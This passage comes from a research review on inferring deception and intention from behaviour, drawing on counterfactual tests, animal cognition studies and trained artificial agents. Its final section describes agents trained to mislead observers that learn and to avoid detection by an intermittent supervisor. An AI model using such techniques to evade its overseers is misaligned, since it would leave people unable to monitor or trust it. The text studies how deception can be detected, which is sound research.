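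Five extra scenarios raised the average quotient to 0.78, above the threshold, but the scope of agency was still 0.33. With 20 extra scenarios (21 traces in all), the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope of agency was 0.50, and the method produced evidence that the car had acted intentionally. The researchers then compared this car with two others, and the thesis describes how they had built each one.

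| Car | Traces used | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

The three cars were hard to tell apart on the original trace, but one counterfactual scenario in which the car had more control was enough to show a clear difference. The second car's quotient stayed near 0.53 however many scenarios the researchers added. Cano Córdoba regards such intermediate values as a sign of recklessness or negligence.

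The results match how the researchers built the cars, but the researchers made both the cars and the trace by hand to illustrate the method. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary and says proper validation would require comparing the verdicts with people's judgements. The method also needs an accurate model of everything relevant and exact access to the policy. An investigator studying a neural network would first have to translate its behaviour into a policy for that model.

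The method doesn't examine the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera misreads 30 km/h speed signs as 80. The car accelerates to 80 km/h in every 30 km/h zone, so it appears to be speeding on purpose, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. He defends the method by arguing that other road users face the same danger either way. That may be enough to decide whether to recall the car, but not to tell deception from error.

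### Both tests in the war game

In the war game, the target attacks if and only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore avoids attack with probability 1 if it defends and 0 if it retreats, so its scope of agency over avoiding attack is 1 − 0 = 1. A deceiver that always defends has an intention-quotient of 1, the highest possible.

A signaller that likes defending and doesn't care whether it is attacked also has a quotient of 1, and so does an honest signaller when it is strong. A quotient of 1 shows that no other choices would have suited the outcome better, but not that the agent made its choices to bring that outcome about. Counterfactual scenarios can't distinguish two agents that both defend in all of them.

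Guaranteeing that the target won't attack distinguishes a deceiver from a signaller that likes defending. In the analysis by Sahbane and colleagues, the deceiver then becomes honest and retreats when weak, whereas the other signaller would still defend. This change of policy shows that the deceiver had wanted to prevent an attack, but not that it represented the target's belief about the deceiver's strength. It may have learned only that this target attacks whatever retreats.

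### Different beliefs and wants behind the same behaviour

The guarantee holds here because the deceiver understands how the target behaves. Suppose a third signaller wants to be attacked, perhaps to draw fire away from others, and mistakenly believes that the target attacks those that *defend*. It gets 2 for being attacked and, like the deceiver, 1 for the action that suits its strength, so it also always defends. If it learns that no attack will come, only its preference about its own action matters, so it retreats when weak, as the deceiver does. Someone applying the behavioural test would conclude that it had intended to avoid an attack, when it had intended to provoke one. The theorem does not cover this signaller, because its false belief keeps it from playing optimally in the real game.

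Further interventions can help. The table shows what four signallers do when weak. The fourth wants only to take the action that suits its strength, but its sensor always reads "strong".

| Signaller | Ordinary game | Learns that no attack will come | Learns that the target attacks only those that retreat | Learns that it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to avoid attack and understands the game | Defends | Retreats | Defends | Defends |
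| Likes defending | Defends | Defends | Defends | Defends |
| Wants to be attacked and misunderstands the target | Defends | Retreats | Retreats | Defends |
| Wants to suit its action to its strength but has a faulty sensor | Defends | Defends | Defends | Retreats |

The columns distinguish all four only when read together. Guaranteeing an outcome tests what the agent wants, and correcting its information tests whether it was acting on a mistake. The investigator has to be able to change either the outcome or the information without affecting the other, which is easier in a game with two settings than in a building with a guard.

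However, no amount of behavioural evidence can rule out every rival explanation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study attempts to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. They separate the reward function from the *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless.

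Their theorem therefore concerns pairs of planners and rewards. If an investigator assumed that the agent reasoned perfectly and differed from others only in what it believed and wanted, fewer explanations would fit the behaviour, but the table shows that several still could.

One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward, and find three absurd pairs among the simplest that fit any given policy:

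- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that follows the policy regardless;
- a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward; and
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that always takes the lowest.

These pairs are simple because each adds very little to a description of the policy, and any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable account of human wants and biases is much longer. This part of the argument may matter less for a signaller in a small game, whose wants might fit on one line.

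The remaining difficulty also applies to simple agents. Reversing both an agent's planner and its reward leaves its behaviour unchanged and makes the description of the agent barely more complex. For example, a signaller could want the opposite of what the deceiver wants and always choose the action it expects to serve its wants worst. It would match the deceiver in every column of the table and in any column an investigator could add.

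### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation has to be combined with *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Assuming that an agent usually does what it expects will get it what it wants is enough to rule out the reversed signaller.

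Stronger assumptions about an agent let an investigator infer more from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann summarise earlier work which found that, if an agent is always optimal, watching it in a sufficiently varied class of environments leaves only harmless uncertainty about its rewards, such as whether they should all be doubled. Ward and colleagues similarly rely on robust optimality, citing a result by Richens and Everitt that an investigator can recover the correct causal model of an environment from the behaviour of a robust policy oracle. There is no such guarantee for an agent known to make mistakes, even if an observer can predict everything it does in the environments seen so far.

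Another approach is to train a model to separate beliefs from desires. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts an agent's goal from part of its path, using separate channels for the agent's beliefs and desires. To check that the belief channel affected the prediction, the researchers altered it halfway along the path, marking the agent's original goal as closed and alternatives of the same kind as open. They left the desire and path channels unchanged. The predicted probability of the original goal fell, as expected, though the effects were fairly small. The evidence is probably weaker than the 480 test episodes suggest, because they came from only 15 agents and the statistical tests treated them as independent. Because the experiment altered the observer's model rather than the agents, it shows that the model used its belief channel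 as expected, but not that the agents themselves kept beliefs and desires separate.

### Allowing for ability

A clumsy agent can look as if it lacks a goal. Suppose the best possible policy would lure a guard left 90 per cent of the time, while the worst policy and random movement would each do so 10 per cent of the time. A robot with slow motors could manage at most 50 per cent, and it actually manages 46, which is 36 points above the 10 per cent baseline. Dividing by the best possible policy's 80-point gain gives a score of 0.45, which suggests half-hearted effort, but dividing by the 40 points this robot could gain gives 0.9.

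*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the second kind of comparison. An agent scores 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it performs no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities. The experiments tested language models in a world of stacked blocks, where a model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower even if it is doing its best. An investigator could apply the same method to silent agents if the relevant abilities can be tested separately. Cano Córdoba and colleagues could make a similar correction by comparing only policies that the slow robot can carry out.

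*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. Its researchers first test what an agent can do, then change the layout of a grid without making the task harder or easier. An agent that pursues the goal should do about equally well in each version. They also probe the agent's internal states, because they do not think behaviour alone is enough. The equivalent layout test for a feinting robot would be to mirror the building. If the robot then swings right before leaving on the left, its route depends on the layout, whereas a robot that swings left in both versions may just have a habit of turning left.

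*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from an agent's internal mechanisms. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Someone guarding an exit can accept much of this scepticism, because the deceiver and its reversed twin would behave identically whatever the guard did, and so require the same precautions.

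The explanations that matter to the guard are those that fit everything the robot has done so far but predict different behaviour in the future. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses these by studying how far an agent's behaviour determines its world model, including how that model assigns rewards, and which actions remain possible when the environment changes. If a robot has only met guards who could see it, its past behaviour doesn't show whether it would swing left for a blind guard or go straight to the right-hand exit, so a cautious guard would have to prepare for both.

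## How do students of animal behaviour test for deception?

Animal researchers can't question their subjects either, and they rarely know an animal's full history. Their early evidence of deception was mostly reports of chance observations. Later researchers designed experiments in which rival explanations of the same behaviour predict different choices.

### Anecdotes of tactical deception

Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, define tactical deception as using an "honest" act from an animal's normal repertoire in a different context to mislead familiar individuals. For example, an animal might give an alarm call when there is no predator. Members of a primate group know each other well, so Whiten and Byrne expected such acts to be subtle and infrequent. Because published records were sparse and often anecdotal, they asked many primatologists for new reports, sorted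 the reports by each tactic's function, and sketched what the deceiver would have to represent about the other animal's state of mind.

*Cognitive Evolution in Primates* compares species using a large catalogue of such records, adjusted for how much researchers had studied each kind of primate. Baboons and especially chimpanzees had disproportionately many records, while strepsirhines, the group that includes lemurs, had none. The adjustment doesn't correct for how observers interpreted what they saw. For example, one primatologist described females that "pretend" to want to groom a mother when they really want to touch her infant. A critic replied that observers had seen only a female groom a mother and then touch her infant, and had inferred the rest. The primatologist also doubted that experienced mothers were fooled.

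Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, points out that in all these cases the deceiver wants the other animal to *do* something. So an animal could have a good reason to give a false alarm without representing anyone's beliefs, if it has learned that others leave when it calls.

*Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) describes a 1979 experiment in which Woodruff and Premack trained four chimpanzees to show people where food was hidden. They then introduced one person who shared the food and another, wearing a mask, who kept it. Two of the chimpanzees stopped helping the masked person, but only after dozens of trials. By then they could have learned simply to hold back whenever they saw the mask. Later researchers therefore paid particular attention to what animals do the first time they face a situation.

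### Chimpanzees and what a competitor can see

Researchers can test whether an animal takes account of another's knowledge by comparing how it behaves toward an informed competitor and an ignorant one. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food placed on the subordinate's side of two barriers. The subordinate was more likely to approach the food if the dominant had not seen where it was hidden. Fear of the dominant can't explain the difference, because the subordinate had a dominant rival in both cases.

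The 2006 experiment tested whether chimpanzees would hide their approach. Eight chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo competed with an experimenter who sat in a booth with a piece of banana on each side. He had first shown them that he would pull the food away if they came for it. The table shows how often they chose the side where he was less able to see them coming.

| Choice | Average share of approaches that were hidden | Chimpanzees that hid on their first approach | Could hiding earn food? |
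|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the experimenter's back, or in front of him | 81% | 6 of 8 | Yes |
| Towards his chest, or towards his face | 67% | 6 of 8 | No |
| Back or front again, on another day | 79% | 5 of 8 | Yes |
| Opaque barrier, or transparent barrier | 71% | 7 of 8 | No |
| Two barriers, or none | 80% | 6 of 8 | Yes |
| Solid barrier, or split barrier that left the approach partly visible | 77% | 7 of 8 | No |

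The chimpanzees probably did not learn to hide during the experiment, given the first-approach results and the lack of any increase in hiding during the tests. Seven of the eight hid more often than chance overall. The eighth, an adult male, tended to hide at first but later displayed or begged in front of the experimenter.

In a control condition where the experimenter left the room, the chimpanzees showed no preference between the two sides in the first and third tests, so their earlier choices had depended on his presence. The second test was less clear because some chimpanzees disliked the opaque barrier even when he was away. The chimpanzees' preference for it when he was present was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for this dislike.

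Other researchers had suggested that chimpanzees competing for food simply feel safer near barriers. To test this, Hare and colleagues gave chimpanzees a choice between a larger and a smaller barrier, neither of which could hide their approach. The chimpanzees did not prefer the larger one, even though they could get food only by choosing that side.

The split barrier tests whether chimpanzees just avoid seeing a competitor's face, without considering what the competitor can see. One half was at the chimpanzee's eye level and the other stood on the table, so a chimpanzee could avoid seeing the experimenter's face with either the split barrier or the solid one. It still tended to choose the solid one. Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006) added a test with sound in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*. While a human competitor looked away, chimpanzees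 could reach for food through a silent tunnel or one that made a loud noise. They preferred the silent one, which avoiding faces would not explain.

In the 2006 experiment, the chimpanzees sometimes moved one to three metres away from the food before returning by a hidden route. They did this in about 15 per cent of trials in the first two tests, but never when the experimenter was absent and never in the third test, where the barriers already hid their departure. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees were concealing from the experimenter that they were trying to hide.

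They regard this as possible evidence of intentional deception. A hidden approach only keeps the competitor ignorant, which falls short of deception on the traditional definition. The detour comes closer, because walking away could suggest a loss of interest in the food. But the experiment doesn't show that the chimpanzees intended to give that impression, and it couldn't fairly test whether the detour worked because the experimenter knew the design too well.

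### Scrub-jays that have been thieves

Western scrub-jays hide food for later and steal food that other jays have hidden. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) call Emery and Clayton's study of this behaviour a landmark because the jays had to respond to the risk of theft when no competitor was in sight.

In that experiment, each jay hid worms in a sand-filled tray, either while another jay watched from a nearby cage or while a towel blocked the other bird's view. Three hours later, the first jay got its tray back, along with a new one, and could dig up its worms in private. It could then eat them or hide them again (*re-caching*). The table gives the average proportion of recovered worms that the jays re-cached. Each group had seven birds.

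| The jays' earlier experience | After hiding food in view of another jay | After hiding food in private |
|---|---|---|
| Had watched others hide food and stolen it | 44% | 6% |
| Same birds, tested again at a second laboratory | 28% | 8% |
| Had stolen food without watching others hide it | 44% | 9% |
| Had watched others hide food but never stolen it | 10% | 6% |

The difference was statistically significant for the experienced thieves but not for the jays that had never stolen. After being watched, the thieves also put most of the worms they hid again in new places. So neither being watched nor having watched others was enough by itself. *Social cognition by food-caching corvids* (Clayton, Dally and Emery, 2007) also reports that jays without experience of stealing don't take this precaution. The thieves may have used their own experience to anticipate what another bird might do.

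The thieves might instead have become generally more inclined to move food after being watched. To test this, the researchers had them fill one tray in view of another jay and a second in private, one immediately after the other. A general inclination would have applied to both, but when the researchers returned both trays together, the jays re-hid 45 per cent of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4 per cent of those from the private one.

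Moving the worms made the potential thief's belief about their location false, but the jays may have moved them only to keep them safe, without representing what the thief believed.

### Reading behaviour or reading minds

In *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, Penn and Povinelli (2007) dispute claims that such experiments show animals attributing mental states to others. They write that there is little consensus even about what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state.

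To work out that a rival can see some food, an animal has to start from something observable, such as the direction the rival is facing. A mind-reader infers from this that the rival sees the food and will probably go for it. A behaviour-reader uses a rule to predict the rival's approach directly from what it observes. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* gives the example of a rule that others will approach an item if their eyes are open and their bodies face it. Both animals expect the rival to go for the food, so they behave in the same way.

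Sceptics call this the *logical problem*. Changing the barrier or the position of the food doesn't solve it if the animal can still see where its rival is looking. The problem also affects the scrub-jay experiment. The watcher was out of sight when the jays recovered their food, but the jays had seen the watcher earlier and could have remembered where it had been looking.

Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that explanations based on behavioural rules seem ad hoc because each tends to cover only some of the results. They add that there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rules. These points make the explanations less plausible, but they don't solve the logical problem, since one general rule about lines of sight could cover many of the experiments.

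Bugnyar and colleagues adopt a criterion that Whiten proposed and that they say some sceptics accept. Under this criterion, an animal represents a mental state if it groups different causes and effects under a common internal code. Suppose an animal responds to four signs that a rival can see it, and takes the same three precautions each time. Learning each connection separately would require 4 × 3 = 12 links, whereas a common code would require only 4 + 3 = 7. If an animal with a common code learned a fifth sign, it should immediately respond with all three precautions.

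### Ravens and the peephole

*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes a test that Heyes proposed for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee would first try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that looked the same except for their colour. It would then meet other chimpanzees wearing one pair or the other. Colour alone doesn't indicate who can see, so the chimpanzee would have to rely on its own experience of wearing the goggles.

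Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the idea for ravens, using peepholes instead of goggles. Their ravens hid food in one of two adjacent rooms. When the windows between the rooms were open and other ravens could watch, the ravens hiding food finished sooner and returned less often to improve their hiding places. This makes sense because ravens tend to notice an item they see another raven touch. When the windows were closed, the ravens hiding food took longer and returned more often, even though they could hear ravens next door.

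Each raven then learned to look through a peephole in a window cover, watch a person hide cheese in the next room, and go and find it. One raven appeared afraid of the peepholes and dropped out, leaving nine. In the test, the windows were closed, one peephole was open and the next room was empty. A hidden loudspeaker played sounds recorded earlier from ravens in that room with the windows closed.

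The ravens finished hiding food sooner than they had with the windows and peepholes closed (p = 0.012) and made fewer visits to improve their hiding places (p = 0.024). The sounds alone can't explain this, because the ravens had heard similar sounds in the closed-window condition. General wariness of the strange situation is also unlikely to explain it, because the ravens kept going back to look at their hiding places.

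Neither measure differed significantly from its value when the windows were open, although the difference in time taken was close to significant (p = 0.08). With only nine birds, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The results are therefore better evidence that the peephole mattered than that the ravens treated it exactly like an open window.

No other raven had been present when the birds learned to use the peepholes, so they could not have learned then how other ravens behave around peepholes. But a person had been on the other side, calling the bird's name and showing it cheese through the hole. A sceptic could therefore suggest that the ravens had learned that an open peephole means someone is there. A test with an open peephole and a silent room could show whether the open hole alone was enough to change their behaviour. The ravens' internal code might also represent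 the risk of theft rather than being seen, since both would call for the same precautions.

The ravens' understanding of the peephole had limits. An open peephole showed only part of the room, so they could have hidden their food out of view. They made an average of 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, but the difference was not significant. Dogs did not pass a similar test, according to the title of the study with novel barriers.

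### Stress and faulty memory

An animal that moves its food after being watched may not be trying to protect it from a thief, a possibility that the dispute between mind-reading and behaviour-reading leaves out. *Corvid Re-Caching without "Theory of Mind"* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) simulated a "virtual bird" that moves its food after being watched but doesn't remember being watched.

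The virtual bird remembers each place where it has hidden or recovered food, and its memories are stronger if they are recent or repeated. It becomes stressed when another bird is present and when it fails to find food where it expects some. Stress makes it hide more food, which includes moving food it has already hidden. Its behaviour in the experiment comes about as follows:

1. A watching bird causes stress, so the virtual bird moves some of its food around while it is still hiding it.
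2. It therefore remembers many places that no longer contain food.
3. Later, in private, it searches some of those places and finds nothing.
4. These failures cause more stress, so it moves more food.

In simulations of Emery and Clayton's experiment, with seven virtual birds as in the original groups, the birds moved significantly more food after being watched. They also moved more from the tray they had filled while another bird watched than from the one they had filled in private. The researchers then simulated an experiment in which a dominant bird, a subordinate bird or no bird watched. The virtual birds moved the most food after a dominant bird had watched them, as real jays had.

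They also moved a larger share of the food they had hidden near the watching bird. The researchers assumed the birds had learned only one social rule, which was to prefer hiding food far from others. Because of this preference, the nearer tray held fewer worms, so searches there failed more often and caused more stress.

Van der Vaart and colleagues adjusted three numbers in the model to match the real birds, but used the same values across the experiments. They conclude only that these results don't require reasoning about other minds, not that jays never do it. The model doesn't itself explain why only birds that have stolen food move their own. The researchers suggest that these birds know trays can move between cages, and so find a watcher in the next cage more stressful.

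Thom and Clayton (2013) tested the model's predictions with eight jays in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*. Each jay hid marked peanut halves in a single tray during two sessions, one watched and one private. The jays later took out and hid elsewhere a larger share of the peanuts they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private (p = 0.031, one-tailed). This result is hard to explain with the model, because it predicts that a failed search should make a bird move nearby food whether or not the bird was watched while hiding it.

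In the second experiment, Thom and Clayton secretly removed everything the jays had hidden, an average of about 14 peanuts. If losing that many causes stress and stress makes jays hide food, the jays should then have hidden more of the new peanuts they were given. But they hid about as many as when they got back a tray in which they had never stored food. They did seem to notice the loss, since they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the emptied tray.

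These results count against the model's assumption that one general drive controls both hiding food and moving it. They don't rule out a revised model in which stress affects only how often the birds move food. Thom and Clayton acknowledge that they didn't record how often the jays moved each peanut during the first sessions, when the memory errors would begin under the model.

Bugnyar and colleagues also argue against the stress explanation because it predicts that watched birds will return to their hiding places more often, whereas their ravens made fewer visits to improve their hiding places. However, van der Vaart and colleagues had limited their model to scrub-jays and noted that other members of the crow family often hide less food when watched.

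### False alarms

An animal that hides its approach keeps information from a competitor, while one that gives a false alarm can make the competitor believe a predator is nearby. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which cites work by Flower and others, birds called pied babblers are better protected from predators because they respond to the alarm calls of fork-tailed drongos. The drongos also give false alarms and steal the babblers' food.

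These false alarms fit the functional definition of deception that Searcy and Nowicki use. They don't show whether a drongo represents what the babblers believe or has only learned that calling brings food. Researchers could test whether the calls depend on the opportunity to steal by comparing how often drongos call when babblers have food and when they don't, but either kind of drongo might call more often when there is food to steal.

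Even identifying a call as a false alarm can be difficult. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently false alarms were more frequent when competition for food was high. But the researchers had not compared how these calls and alarms caused by real disturbances sounded, or played recordings to see whether monkeys responded to both in the same way. They note that the call might be a general alert or a sign of distress, both of which could also become more common when monkeys compete. *Vocal mimicry in Corvids* says that reports of jays imitating hawks to drive other birds away from food are anecdotal.

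Researchers can play recordings to control which call an animal hears and who appears to be making it. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) used this method with Siberian jays, whose neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at their food. Breeding jays fled sooner and returned later after warnings from former members of their group than after warnings from neighbours or strangers. This shows that the jays take account of who is calling, but it doesn't show what a false caller intends.

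An animal that gives a false alarm in order to make others believe a predator is near would need to represent a belief that it knows to be false. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello's conclusion that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably don't understand false beliefs. Bugnyar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that most of the researchers they discussed saw little evidence that any non-human animal understands false beliefs. They noted that the clearest tests of this ability rely on language, so they instead tested whether ravens understand seeing.

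## What deceptive behaviour have trained agents shown in games and simulations?

Researchers who train artificial agents choose the reward and can often calculate what an observer would conclude at each step, so they know whether they rewarded the agent for misleading someone or only for winning. By contrast, researchers who study ravens and jays can only partly control what the birds have learned from past encounters.

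The survey *AI Deception* distinguishes deception that designers build in through "deceptive reinforcement learning" from deception that arises from other training incentives. When an agent is rewarded for misleading an observer, its success shows that an agent can learn to mislead and how well it does so. It doesn't show that an agent would mislead when deception isn't part of the reward.

### Rewards for misleading an observer

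In deceptive path planning, the designer builds deception into the objective by making the agent's reward depend on the probability that a model observer assigns to each possible goal. In the ambiguity method of Liu and colleagues, the observer assigns higher probability to goals that the path approaches efficiently, so the agent looks for moves that are about equally inefficient for every goal.

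This observer applies the same formula on every journey, whereas a real one might learn from its mistakes. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a truck that carries cash through a city while thieves study its routes. In their simulation, an agent crosses a grid of 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 squares towards one of five possible goals. The observer is a small neural network already trained on honest shortest paths. It receives the first 40 to 60 per cent of each journey and assigns a probability to each goal. After the journey, the observer is updated using the full path and the true goal, and the agent receives the observer's prediction. This process repeats for 400 journeys.

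When the agent arrives, it gets a bonus proportional to the total probability that the observer assigns to goals other than the true one. A route that leaves the observer 20 per cent sure of the true goal earns eight times the bonus of one that leaves it 90 per cent sure. Another term in the training objective favours routes that lead the observer to assign equal probability to all five goals.

The researchers compared their own agent with four others. One was honest, two used the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Lewis and Miller, and the fourth, the "naive" agent, adjusted its policy after every journey in response to the observer's latest prediction. The researchers' agent did this too, but after every second journey it also changed the policy from which its adjustments started, so that the adjusted policy would work better.

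The ambiguity method worked well at first because the observer had seen few deceptive paths, but its routes hardly varied and the observer soon learned to infer the goal from them. The naive agent's goal also became easier to infer. The new agent kept the observer's probability for the true goal lowest throughout, and its paths were slightly longer.

The main score is the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's true goal, and it doesn't distinguish ignorance from false belief. An observer with no idea where the agent is going assigns the true goal a probability of 0.2. A low score could mean that the observer is uncertain, which the extra term in the objective encourages, or that it confidently expects the wrong goal.

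In a second experiment, pursuers called "pirates" headed for whichever goal the observer rated most likely and tried to catch the agent on the way. The researchers took the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 journeys and ran 100 trials with each pairing. Every agent was caught more often as its observer learned, but the new agent's capture rate rose most slowly and was always the lowest.

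Cao and colleagues attribute this advantage to anticipation. They argue that the ideal update includes a term for how the agent's current route will change what the observer learns. However, the update rule they give omits this term, and they simplified the rule further in the experiments. The variety of the agent's routes may explain the result equally well. The new agent's routes kept spreading into new patterns, while the naive agent's stayed much alike, and an observer can't learn a reliable clue from openings that keep changing.

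The paper also doesn't make clear whether the true goal changed between journeys. If it stayed the same for all 400, the observer could have learned to name it without looking at the route. Part of the older methods' decline would then have had little to do with how they moved, although the comparison between agents would still be valid.

In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) studied a robot boat and a small drone whose supervisor observed them only occasionally. They report that the vehicles reached a private goal in at least 97 per cent of trials and avoided detection almost as long as agents that always behaved as the supervisor expected. The supervisor was a fixed statistical test, so the study measured detection rather than anyone's belief.

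### Rewards for being hard to predict

Shymanski and colleagues rewarded agents for defeating a predictor of their actions, without modelling what an observer believes about their goals. If the predictor is right a fraction A of the time, the reward at the end of an episode is

[(1 − λ) × outcome + λ × (1 − 2A)] × steps left.

The outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and λ sets how much unpredictability counts. The table gives the value of the part in square brackets when λ is 0.5.

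| Outcome | Predictor always wrong | Right half the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

With these weights, an agent earns no more for a success that the predictor fully predicted than for a failure that it could not predict at all, so training can fail to favour agents that succeed.

In the first environment, an agent starts in the top left of a grid and has to reach a randomly placed goal. An adversary that doesn't know where the goal is has a 15 per cent chance of adding an obstacle at each step. It places obstacles at random at first, then tries to block the directions the agent has favoured. The researchers trained nine agents with different values of λ. The agents became harder to predict as λ rose, and the agent trained at 0.8 best combined reaching the goal with avoiding prediction. At 1.0, reaching the goal mattered only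 because it ended the episode sooner, and the agent reached it less reliably.

In the second environment, a minnow has to get past a shark. Four minnows, trained with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each played 300 test episodes against a shark as fast as they were. The minnow trained at 0.5 had the best balance of winning and being hard to predict, while those with more weight on unpredictability played inconsistently.

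The deception score concerns only the experimenters' own predictor, but the adversary on the grid does respond to the agent's habits, so an agent with no regular habits may well have caused it to put obstacles in the wrong places. Misplaced obstacles would help the agent reach its goal, and the researchers report how often it did so, but they don't report what the adversary expected. They also leave open how their agents would do against opponents that learn. The decline of the older path planners in the experiments by Cao and colleagues suggests that success against a fixed opponent may not last.

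### Luring without a reward for it

The minnow trained with λ = 0 received no reward for resisting prediction. According to Shymanski and colleagues, it still drew the shark inward before turning towards the far wall. The minnow trained with λ = 0.5 swam briefly at the shark and then wove past it. The researchers compare this manoeuvre to how prey bait and lure predators.

The first minnow behaved in a way that looks misleading, and the behaviour arose from playing to win. The minnow was rewarded for reaching the far wall and, at each step, for being close to it. But the evidence is the experimenters' interpretation of sample paths, and this shark only chases the minnow's current position, so it has no expectation about where the minnow will go that could be proved false. A minnow can learn that swimming one way draws the shark that way, and then swim through the gap the shark leaves.

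In hidden-role games, some players secretly work against the rest. Puthumanaillam and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on such games by Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser among the evidence that agents can learn to mislead others by exploiting ambiguity. A traitor's cooperative moves are not enough to show that it is misleading the other players, since cooperating early in a game may help it regardless of what they believe about its role. To test this, an investigator could run the same game with every role visible. If the traitor cooperates just as much, it was probably not cooperating to hide its role.

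### Is a bluff more than random play?

A poker player can bluff without speaking, by betting on a weak hand. A program has to bluff some of the time to play well, which makes its bluffs hard to interpret.

Suppose a signaller is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and the pot holds one chip. The signaller can show its hand, which wins the pot if the hand is strong and loses it if the hand is weak, or it can bet a chip. If it bets, the target either gives up the pot or calls by adding a chip of its own. After a call, the signaller wins the whole pot if its hand is strong and nothing if it is weak.

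If the signaller bets only on strong hands, the target should give up whenever it sees a bet. The signaller then wins the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5 chips. At equilibrium, it also bets on half of its weak hands, so a third of its bets are bluffs. The target would gain 2 by calling a bluff and lose 1 by calling a strong hand, so calling gains it nothing on average (1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1). The target calls half the time, which raises the signaller's average from a strong hand to 1.5. A bluff wins 1 as often as it loses 1, so bluffs earn nothing themselves and raise the signaller's overall average to 0.75 only by getting its strong bets called.

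Whether this bluff counts as deception depends on the definition. When the signaller bets on a weak hand, the probability the target assigns to the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is misinformation by Skyrms's measure, even though the target's probabilities are correct given how often the signaller bluffs.

The equilibrium bluff is not deception under the intention-based definition. Against a target that calls half the time, an honest signaller that never bluffs also earns 0.75. Because the honest policy does as well without any guarantee about what the target will do, the definition's minimality condition rules out an intention to make the target give up. This fits the idea that the signaller is only randomising as the equilibrium requires, although many poker players would say they do intend to win the pot when they bluff.

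An agent that bluffs for its effect on a particular target should change how often it bluffs when that target's habits change.

| How often the target calls | Average gain from a bluff | Best policy with a weak hand |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.5 | Always bluff |
| Half the time | 0 | Either |
| Three quarters of the time | −0.5 | Never bluff |

An agent that bluffs on half its weak hands against all three targets is following a fixed rule. If it instead always bluffs against the target that rarely calls, it intends to make that target fold, because the bluff gains it something that honesty wouldn't and it would have no reason to risk a chip if the target were going to fold anyway. Even so, it may have learned only how often this target calls, without representing what the target believes about the agent's hand.

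The same approach would suit Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces and can advance a weak piece as if it were a strong one. To test whether a trained agent does this for its effect on the opponent, an investigator could pair it with an opponent that can see the ranks and visibly acts on them. An agent that adapts to its opponent should stop advancing weak pieces this way, while one that plays a fixed mixture of moves would continue.

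### Agents built to model each other

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, gave their agents the means to mislead others but didn't reward them for doing so. The simplest agents react to events without modelling anyone. A level-0 agent assumes that the other player is one of these simple agents and works out which kind. A level-1 agent assumes that the other player is at level 0, so it can predict what that player will come to believe. The researchers built these nested models into the agents, which use them to plan.

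The main game has two players and lasts 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in tenths. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, neither gets anything.

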